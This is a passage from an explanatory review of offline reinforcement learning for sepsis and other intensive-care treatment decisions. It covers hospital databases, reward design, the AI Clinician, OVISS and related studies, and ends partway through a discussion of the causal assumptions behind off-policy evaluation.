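# Learning treatment policies from hospital records while respecting clinician and patient preferences

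## Sepsis care, hospital records and learned treatment policies

A learned treatment policy is a rule, computed from the records of past patients, that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment at each point in time. Researchers compute such rules with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may come late. Sepsis in intensive care is a much-studied example. Doctors adjust intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs many times a day and disagree about the best doses, and large databases record what they gave and whether the patient lived. Researchers have also tried the approach on ventilator settings and diabetes treatment. There is disagreement about whether old records can support such rules and whose idea of a good outcome the rules should serve.

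### Sepsis and the choice between fluid and vasopressors

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* puts the toll for 2021 at 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths, nearly a third of all deaths that year. The working definition comes from a task force of 19 specialists, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*. A patient meets it when an infection brings an acute rise of two or more points on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. This score grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Some of its thresholds:

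| Organ system | Measure | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Blood oxygen pressure divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in (mm Hg) | 400 or more | under 300 | under 100, with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per µL) | 150 or more | under 100 | under 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 2.0–5.9 | over 12.0 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, then drug doses | 70 mm Hg or more | low-dose dopamine, or any dobutamine | norepinephrine over 0.1 µg/kg/min, or an equivalent |
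| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 10–12 | under 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) or urine output | under 1.2 | 2.0–3.4 | over 5.0, or urine under 200 mL a day |

A patient with suspected infection and a score of 2 or more has about a 10% risk of dying in hospital. Septic shock is the severe form of sepsis, with low blood pressure and signs of poor tissue perfusion. It is treated with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine or vasopressin that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Under the criteria of Singer and colleagues, a patient in septic shock still needs a vasopressor to maintain a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg after adequate fluid, and has a blood lactate level above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

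The circulation row of the SOFA score reflects the doctor's treatment decisions as well as the patient's illness, which matters for anyone who learns from these scores. A patient with a pressure below 70 mm Hg scores 1. If a doctor then starts a small dose of norepinephrine, the score rises to 3, even if the pressure recovers.

A revised SOFA score appeared in late 2025. It keeps the six organs and the 0–4 grades, but moves several thresholds and counts newer drugs and breathing support. In *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) describe these changes, warn that the new version may not fit established datasets, and advise researchers to calculate both versions for a while. The revision seems to make little difference to who is classified as having sepsis, since 96.8% of patients in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* scored 2 or more on both versions.

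Fluid and vasopressors both raise blood pressure, fluid by refilling the circulation and vasopressors by tightening the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can cut the blood supply to an organ. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* give rough estimates of these effects from four randomised trials. Per 1,000 patients, early vasopressors were associated with 23 fewer cases of fluid in the lungs (95% interval 10 to 32 fewer) and perhaps 4 more cases of organ damage from lost blood supply (2 fewer to 21 more).

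Current guidance from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours and a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. After that, it leaves the choice between generous and sparing fluid to the individual case, and researchers aim their policies at that choice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describe sepsis resuscitation as a field with wide variation in practice and no clear best solution. This variation is useful to researchers because the records would hold no treatments to compare if every doctor treated every patient alike.

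### What the databases hold

Three American databases recur in this work, and researchers can use all of them after taking a short course and signing an agreement. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released twelve years of records from one Boston teaching hospital in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents a version of its successor that covers later years at the same hospital. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the third, which draws on a remote-monitoring service that Philips runs for hospitals across the United States.

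| Database | Hospitals and years | Patients in intensive care | Stays | Deaths on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One, 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults | 53,423 | In hospital, and later ones from a federal death file |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | The same one, 2008–2022 | 65,366 | 94,458 | Up to one year after the last discharge |
| eICU | 208, 2014–2015 | 139,367 | 200,859 | In hospital only |

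An average admission in MIMIC-III has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results, and nurses verified vital signs about once an hour. The database also records infusions, drug orders, diagnoses and billing codes. The typical adult was 66 years old and spent two days in intensive care, and 11.5% of adults died in hospital. In eICU, sepsis is the most common group of admission diagnoses, with about 18,000 stays.

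The gaps affect the fluid and vasopressor records that a policy for these treatments must learn from. The Boston hospital used two bedside information systems during the MIMIC-III years, and their fluid records differed so much in structure that Johnson and colleagues left them in separate tables. In eICU, 27% of hospitals have no data in the table for continuous infusions, where vasopressors appear. A researcher who reads an empty table as "no vasopressor" will misclassify any patients at those hospitals who received one.

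Doctors' reasons are even harder to recover. MIMIC-III includes progress notes, but MIMIC-IV's free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, and eICU's curators removed all free-text notes. Yet the Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells doctors to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, using signs such as mottled or ashen skin. A doctor may start norepinephrine early because of these signs, and a researcher working from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values may see no reason for it.

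The databases record little about patients' own aims. The eICU software has a field for the stated goals of care, but it is empty at 63% of hospitals. The databases also don't measure how well survivors walk, think or manage alone after discharge, although Singer and colleagues note that sepsis often leaves lasting physical, psychological and cognitive disability. Even survival rates depend on the length of follow-up. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that 11.6% of intensive-care stays in an earlier version of the database ended in death in hospital, while one-year mortality was 38.6%. A study that tracks only deaths in hospital therefore counts many patients who died within the year as successes.

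MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012, so a policy learned on MIMIC-III and tested on all of MIMIC-IV may be tested on some of the patients it was learned from. Researchers cannot match the duplicates individually because the curators issued new patient numbers, so the curators offer a subset of MIMIC-III that excludes the shared patients. eICU gives a cleaner test because MIMIC's Boston hospital is not part of the eICU programme, so the patients and doctors are different.

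### Twelve hours as three decisions

To learn from such records, researchers first divide each hospital stay into time steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which each step lasts four hours. For example, the first twelve hours of a hypothetical 70 kg woman's stay with pneumonia and falling blood pressure would be three steps.

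| Step | State at the start | Treatment over the next four hours | Action (fluid level, vasopressor level) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hours 0–4) | Pressure 54 mm Hg, lactate 4.1 mmol/L | 2,100 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 1 (hours 4–8) | Pressure 59, lactate 3.4 | 600 mL, norepinephrine up to 0.10 µg/kg/min | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 2 (hours 8–12) | Pressure 67, lactate 2.1 | 300 mL, norepinephrine up to 0.06 | (1, 1) | 100 if the record ends here with her alive |

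The state is the patient's recorded condition. The table shows two measurements, but Sun and Tang use 38 and have a neural network condense everything recorded up to that moment into a shorter list of numbers. The action is the treatment chosen. They sort the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. For a four-hour step, the fluid levels are none, under 500 mL, 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 2,000, and 2,000 or more. The vasopressor levels are none and four ranges divided at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 µg/kg/min. The reward is a numerical score for what followed. Here it is 100 at the end of the record if the patient survives, and 0 otherwise.

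A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption fails for real patients whenever the state leaves out relevant information. Two patients with a blood pressure of 59 are in different positions if one has had two litres of fluid and the other none, which is why the condensed history matters.

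A four-hour step is long for septic shock because it can contain the guideline's entire initial treatment of 30 mL/kg of fluid within three hours and then a vasopressor if needed. The record would show the same action whether this patient's doctor started norepinephrine ten minutes after she arrived or at hour 3. A policy built on these steps is therefore little help in deciding the order of the two treatments early on, which is much of what doctors argue about. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps, a practice they trace to the AI Clinician, a dosing system from 2018.

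A policy specifies an action for each state, or assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions. The behaviour policy is the pattern of treatment that clinicians followed in the records. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers estimate it. Sun and Tang find the recorded states most similar to a given state and count how often clinicians chose each action. If clinicians chose action (2, 2) in 30 of the 100 states most similar to this patient's at hour 4, the estimated probability of that action is 0.30.

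The return is the sum of rewards over a patient's stay, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{k} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses with each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and a record that ends after three steps with the patient alive, the return is

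$$0 + 0.99 \times 0 + 0.99^2 \times 100 = 98.01.$$

If she had died, the return would be 0. Records can last 80 hours, or 20 steps, and a patient who survives to the end of one that long has a return of $0.99^{19} \times 100$, about 82.6. The discount thus favours a quick recovery over a slow one, whether or not this is intended. Its effect also depends on the length of the time step. With one-hour steps, the return after the same 80 hours would be about 45.2. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the patients it might treat. Sun and Tang evaluate a finished policy with a discount factor of 1, so every survivor has a return of 100 and an average return of 75 means that 75% of patients survive.

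### Learning without experiments

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. A program that learns a board game makes bad moves, loses, and adjusts. A program that learned this way on patients would give some of them doses that nobody has reason to think safe, and they may die as a result. Randomised trials also experiment on patients, but with consent and oversight, and they compare a few strategies that doctors already consider reasonable. Trials cannot search widely among possible courses of treatment, because 25 possible actions at each of 20 steps allow about $9 \times 10^{27}$ of them.

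Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of past records, without new experimentation, so it requires nothing further from patients. The ethics boards waived individual consent for MIMIC-III because the project did not affect anyone's care and the curators had removed identifying details. But the method cannot test its estimates on patients, so if it overrates a dose that doctors almost never gave, it cannot correct the error. Sun and Tang therefore bar their method from choosing actions whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold.

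Confounding distorts a treatment's apparent effect when something influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Doctors give the most norepinephrine to the patients nearest death, so the drug looks deadly if an analysis of the records ignores how sick the patients were.

Overlap means that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients the treatment the new policy recommends. If they never did, the records contain no outcomes for judging the recommendation.

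Researchers therefore have to check whether any learned policy would perform as the records suggest. They usually begin with off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under the behaviour policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. A common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy's advice, so the estimate may rest on few people. The effective sample size shows how few, by giving the number of equally weighted patients that would carry the same information as the reweighted records. A hospital can later try silent evaluation, which runs the system on live patient data without showing its advice to the treating team. This can expose faulty inputs and strange recommendations, but it cannot show what the policy's own doses would have done, because patients still get the team's treatment.

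The other question is whether the reward matches what the people concerned want. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* defends hospital mortality as the main outcome, arguing that intensive care exists to save lives. Many patients would agree, within limits. Researchers look for those limits through preference elicitation, which uses structured questions to learn how people trade one outcome against another. They can turn the answers into a utility, a number for how good an outcome is to someone, here with death at 0 and full recovery at 1.

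Suppose that under policy A 80 of 100 patients survive, 40 of them with lasting disability, and under policy B 76 survive, 19 of them with lasting disability. If every survivor earns a reward of 100, A has the higher average score. Someone who values life with that disability at 0.6 of life without it would give A an average score of 64 and B 68.4, and would choose B, as would anyone who values it below about 0.81.

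## Retrospective studies that learn a policy

Researchers mostly use a hospital database to compute the policy with the highest estimated return, then compare it with what clinicians did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues established this approach in 2018 with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Later teams have changed the algorithm, the reward or the drug, and their results depend heavily on these choices.

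### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis. It was developed using 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, with up to 72 hours of data from around the estimated onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour blocks. Each block has 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, called states, and the policy gives the same advice for every block in a state.

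The 25 actions combine fluid and vasopressor levels as in Sun and Tang's scheme, but with different cutoffs. For nonzero doses, the cutoffs are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 µg/kg/min for vasopressors and 50, 180 and 530 mL per four hours for fluids. The top fluid level includes both 600 mL and the two litres that a guideline may call for early on, so the policy cannot distinguish between them. The reward is 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not.

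The researchers used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. These counts give the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, from which they could compute the value of an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the expected return from there on. An algorithm called policy iteration computes the value of every state under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest value in each state. It repeats these two steps until no switch brings an improvement.

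Suppose clinicians gave 100 patients in the same state a small dose of norepinephrine, and 70 moved to a state with a value of 60 and 30 to a state with a value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of that dose is $0.99 \times (0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 10)$, or about 44.6. If fluid alone led to each of the two states half the time, its value would be about 34.7, and the policy would switch to norepinephrine. The value of the starting state would then rise, and so would the value of every earlier action that leads to it, which is how a death weeks later can affect the advice for the first hours.

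Clustering can divide the same patients in many ways, so the team built 500 versions of the model. They kept the one whose policy had the highest estimated value in the remaining 20% of MIMIC-III, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals from the same remote-monitoring programme as eICU.

Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the policy, they would have received them 30% of the time, and less fluid on average. The median estimated return was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. Without discounting, these returns would correspond to about 92% and 78% of patients surviving, so deaths would fall by nearly two thirds. That would be a surprisingly large benefit from adjusting two familiar treatments, especially as Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts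 to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

Their second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients who received close to the recommended doses and rose as the gap widened in either direction. This would happen if the policy were right, but also if doctors and the policy agreed most often about less ill patients. The policy's inputs also included some laboratory results that clinicians would not yet have had when they chose the dose.

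Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They had restricted the policy to actions that clinicians took relatively often. Clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so in nearly a third of states the policy still recommended something they rarely did. The team also used their model to simulate patients under the clinicians' own policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This supports the model's predictions for ordinary treatment, but it cannot test predictions for doses that patients did not receive. The team described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

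### Why untried treatments look good

With only 750 states, the AI Clinician's makers could count what followed each action. Many later teams keep the measurements as continuous numbers and train a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best treatments afterwards. The standard method, Q-learning, adjusts the network to reduce this error:

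$$L_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average runs over recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state $s'$. The network's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy that keeps the target steady.

The maximum can make Q-learning overestimate values because it covers every action $a'$ in the next state, including actions that clinicians never took there. The network still estimates the values of those actions, but no recorded outcome corrects the estimates, and the maximum selects ones that happen to be too high. Suppose all 25 actions have a true value of 70 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 80, so Q-learning values the next state at about 80 and passes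 the excess back to the estimate for the previous action.

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early attempt by Raghu and colleagues to limit the problem. They learned doses of fluid and vasopressor with a double network, in which one network picks the best action and another scores it. This reduces the overestimation that comes from choosing the action with the highest estimated value, but it adds no information about untried doses. In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, a policy learned with the same type of network tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, while the clinicians in MIMIC-III had mostly given low ones.

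Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the error:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q_\theta(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big] + L_{\text{TD}}$$

The first term in the brackets rises with the highest estimates in a state, whichever actions they belong to. The second is the average estimate for the actions that clinicians took in that state, as recorded in the data $D$. Training shrinks the difference between the two terms, which pushes down high estimates for untried actions and holds up the estimates for recorded ones. For example, if clinicians always chose the first of two possible actions in a state, and the network's estimates are 0.7 for that action and 1.0 for the untried one, the bracket equals about 0.85. If the untried action's estimate drops to 0.3, the bracket falls to about 0.51. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight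 the penalty gets relative to fitting the recorded outcomes.

Batch-constrained methods restrict the choice of action instead. Sun and Tang's bar on rare actions is a simple version:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,\pi_b(a \mid s)\,\ge\,\tau} Q(s,a)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the estimated behaviour policy and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the policy cannot choose a dose that clinicians gave to 3% of similar patients, however high its estimated value. Training applies the same limit when it takes the maximum over actions, so the overestimate doesn't spread to earlier states. Implicit Q-learning, a related method, avoids the maximum over all actions and learns the value of each state only from recorded actions.

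These methods keep the policy closer to current practice by discouraging rare treatments, whether a treatment is rare because it is dangerous or because few doctors have adopted it yet. They also don't correct for confounding, which can distort the estimates even for a treatment that thousands of patients received.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) addresses a narrower decision than the AI Clinician's, which is when to start vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine does not raise blood pressure enough, but trials have not settled the timing. The study covers 14,453 patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine, at 232 American hospitals. The team learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 other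 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a hospital group in Pittsburgh.

The study divided each patient's record into one-hour steps, starting an hour after the onset of shock and ending with recovery, death, discharge from intensive care or hour 120. The state combined baseline facts such as age and existing illness with 14 hourly features, including blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose. The only decision was whether to start vasopressin, so the rule doesn't cover its dose or when to stop it.

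The reward combined death with short-term signs of recovery. A review by intensive-care clinicians, The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour of survival | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure rises from below 65 mm Hg to 65 or more within four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
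| Death | −20 |

These points lead to odd trade-offs. The Bottom Line notes that, if only the survival and death points count, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. Counted the same way, a patient who dies after 120 hours scores 100, about four times as much as the one who left after 24. The study's discount factor of 0.99 narrows this gap, but the patient who dies after 120 hours still scores about 64 and the one who left about 21.

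The reward may also favour vasopressin for reasons largely unrelated to recovery. Because vasopressin raises blood pressure, doctors can often turn the norepinephrine down, which earns a point. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so a reduction from 0.12 to 0.09 µg/kg/min can also lower the SOFA score and earn three more points, even if the patient is no better. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival partly to avoid this kind of problem. They cited trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival.

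In the three outside datasets, the rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than received it, and at an earlier stage of illness.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that time | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at that time (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

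The rule mainly changes which patients get vasopressin. Its median start is only an hour earlier than the clinicians', and in MIMIC-IV it is an hour later. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, and clinicians started it in the recommended hour for 338 of them (14%).

The team then compared hours in which the clinicians' action matched the rule with hours in which it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Patients whose care matched had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). Their odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower (0.47), while their odds of needing a ventilator were the same. The estimated return was 31 points higher under the rule than under the clinicians' treatment (15 to 52). Simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than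 the clinicians' practice.

Several of the team's own checks gave weaker results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unused patients from the California hospitals | Return 15 points higher (−48 to 129) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | Odds ratio for death 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | No significant effect |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | No significant effect |
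| Adjustment for hospital and unit, Pittsburgh data | Odds ratio for death 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

Some of these results can be explained without faulting the policy. The California test group had only 628 patients, so a wide interval is expected, and two-hour steps may be too coarse for a decision where an hour matters. The equal-weights result is more serious. The Bottom Line points out that the original weights look arbitrary, with no basis in clinical absolutes or patients' preferences. If the benefit depends on those weights, so does the advice to give vasopressin to nearly nine patients in ten.

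Confounding is the other concern. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor could explain away the lower mortality if it were associated with both following the rule and death, each with a risk ratio of about 1.46. Their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could affect both whether the rule was followed and whether the patient died. They also suggest that patients who received vasopressin early may have been getting closer attention from staff.

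A retrospective study of this kind can show where practice varies, what a policy would recommend for real patients, and whether patients who happened to receive similar care did better. That may be enough to choose a rule for a randomised trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues call for before bedside use. Such a study cannot show how many more patients would live if hospitals adopted the rule, because doctors chose the treatments for reasons that the records only partly contain. This study also could not show how survivors fared, since it had no data on their later thinking or physical function.

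Several members of the OVISS team also worked on a two-drug version. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used eICU and MIMIC-IV to learn when to give vasopressin and how much norepinephrine to give with it. They tried several ways of expressing the norepinephrine dose, and how often the policy recommended vasopressin varied widely between them. Clinicians gave vasopressin 39% of the time. The policy recommended it 12% of the time when it could change the norepinephrine dose by at most 0.1 µg/kg/min per step, and 97% of the time when the limit was 0.2.

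The limit may not be the only cause, because the team tuned the conservative penalty separately for each design, and the first of these two policies had a very small penalty while the second had none. Even so, a patient's need for vasopressin does not depend on how a programmer encodes the dose of another drug. A hospital offered only one of these policies could not tell how easily the advice could have been different.

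### Diuretics, steroids and insulin

Researchers have applied the same methods to drugs with slower effects. Loop diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water, and doctors use them when fluid collects in the lungs. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital by patients who needed oxygen within a day of arrival. At six each morning, for up to eight days, their policy recommends a loop diuretic for the next 24 hours, recommends none, or leaves the choice to the clinician. The reward comes when the stay ends or reaches eight days, whichever is earlier. It is 100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for death.

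Their procedure, PROP-RL, uses several safeguards against overconfidence. A neural network condenses 243 features, and clustering groups the results into 60 states. The procedure combines a batch-constrained method with a penalty on poorly documented choices, using the settings that performed best across ten splits of the data. The policy leaves the decision to clinicians in states where neither choice seems to affect the outcome much.

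This last step removed most of the advice. The policy defers in 36 of the 60 states and follows the clinicians' majority choice in another 22. In the other two, it opposes usual practice by always recommending a diuretic, which clinicians gave there about a third of the time.

The team held back the 6,805 stays from 2019 for testing. They estimated that the policy would lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval for the reduction just reaches zero. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the number of stays. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (0.4 to 2.8). Both estimates correspond to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all of the apparent benefit is in that group.

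Patients in the disputed states were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain the doctors' caution. If doctors withheld diuretics from the frailest of these patients, the drug would look better than it is. But the disagreement is narrow, so a trial could focus on one clear question in a group that doctors can identify. Without the deferral step, the team could not obtain a usable policy, because every candidate differed so much from the clinicians' choices that its effective sample size fell below a tenth of the validation set.

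Glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation, are a disputed treatment for sepsis. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV and tested the resulting policy on 372 in eICU. The policy chooses among ten daily dose levels during the first week in intensive care, from none to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. It used steroids less than clinicians did. Among the eICU patients, for example, it recommended steroids for 22% on the first day, while clinicians gave them to 47%.

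The choice of patients makes this advice hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone with no record of steroid treatment. They could therefore compare days with and without steroids, but could not compare treated patients with patients who never received the drug. A doctor deciding whether to start steroids cannot know which patients would have qualified for the study.

The estimated returns are a more serious problem. For MIMIC-IV, the paper reports 1.94 under the policy and 1.84 under the clinicians. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the clinicians' average from survival alone should be about 0.23. The paper also tests a version with small daily bonuses for a falling SOFA score and better blood sugar, which could add at most 1.05 over seven days, for a total of 1.28. The clinicians' figure of 1.84 is higher than either reward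 allows, so the claimed advantage of 0.10 cannot be translated into lives saved.

Insulin gives faster feedback, because a blood test soon shows whether a dose worked. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents a public dataset of 12,209 patients from MIMIC-IV who received insulin infusions in intensive care. The dataset has 376,310 decisions, one at each blood glucose measurement, when a clinician would be most likely to want advice. The action is to continue the infusion unchanged, stop it, or change the rate by one of 14 amounts. In the paper's first experiments, the reward depends on the next glucose reading, with heavy penalties for readings that are too high or too low.

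Frost and Harris kept the real times of the decisions because fixed time blocks can misrepresent what happened between decisions. They trained conservative and implicit Q-learning in two ways. One version discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per decision, however long the gap. The other discounts them by a factor of 0.999 per minute, or about 0.94 after one hour and 0.79 after four. Both versions used the same patients, measurements and available doses, but the learned policies differed. All the policies had higher estimated returns than the clinicians' treatment, and implicit Q-learning with per-minute discounting had the highest.

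A glucose reward makes learning easier because it arrives after every decision, whereas death is rare in this group (91.4% of patients were alive after 28 days). But better glucose readings do not guarantee better survival. The dataset records survival at several points up to 28 days, so other researchers can check whether a policy that scores well on glucose also scores well on survival.

### A policy built on a language model

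Language models can read a patient's measurements as labelled text and write an explanation that a clinician can check. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used one to choose among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the clinicians in MIMIC-III. Every four hours, the model assigns each combination a probability, and the system samples eight suggestions from those probabilities. A separate numerical model then selects the suggestion with the highest estimated value, favouring those on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. A second language model writes the rationale after the choice, so persuasive wording cannot influence the dose.

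This procedure limits how far the policy can depart from the imitation model, though the limit is fairly loose. If the top-ranked action has a probability of 0.05, the chance that it appears among eight draws is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^8 \approx 0.34$$

An action that the imitation model would choose once in twenty times can therefore become the choice a third of the time.

Pei and colleagues tested the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training. On a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, its estimated return was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (interval 0.091 to 0.300). If this difference translated directly into survival, it would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues warn against that reading, and caution is justified because their estimator capped nearly half of the weights it used to adjust for differences from the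 clinicians' choices. It also gave random treatment a value of −1.50, which is below the bottom of the scale. Among 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the policy's estimated advantage was 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172).

The gain did not seem to come from the language model itself. Before the selection step, a purely numerical model that imitated the clinicians had the same estimated value as the language model by one of the two estimation methods, and selection improved both models. Without training on clinicians' choices, Qwen3-4B had a lower estimated return than the clinicians, although the interval was wide.

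*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The language model converts short descriptions of the patient's severity, recent response to treatment and current risks into numbers, and a separate model chooses the dose. In the system of Pei and colleagues, the main practical advantage of language is that clinicians can compare the advice with the measurements behind it. In their demonstration, the policy recommends more fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a large amount of fluid, and a reviewer lowers the dose. The written rationale does not explain how the system chose the dose, because the model that writes the rationale never receives the estimated values used to make that choice.

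## What records can prove about an untried policy

The studies so far estimate how patients would have fared under treatments their doctors did not choose. No database contains those outcomes, so researchers have to make assumptions about what a recorded treatment means, why doctors chose it, and how often they chose something else. All three assumptions are harder to justify in intensive care.

### The three assumptions

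Consistency means that a patient who received a treatment had the outcome she would have had if the policy had assigned it. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write this as $Y = Y(A)$, where $A$ is the treatment given, $Y$ is the recorded outcome and $Y(a)$ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment $a$. Consistency fails when one label covers several treatments. If doctors mostly gave 600 mL under the AI Clinician's top fluid level but a hospital following the policy gives two litres, the recorded outcomes come from a different treatment.

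The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding at any step. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each patient would fare under any of the treatments. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) explain in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* why this is almost always false in hospital data. Clinicians act on observations and conversations that nobody enters in the record. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so a condition such as undiagnosed heart failure may delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, without appearing in the data.

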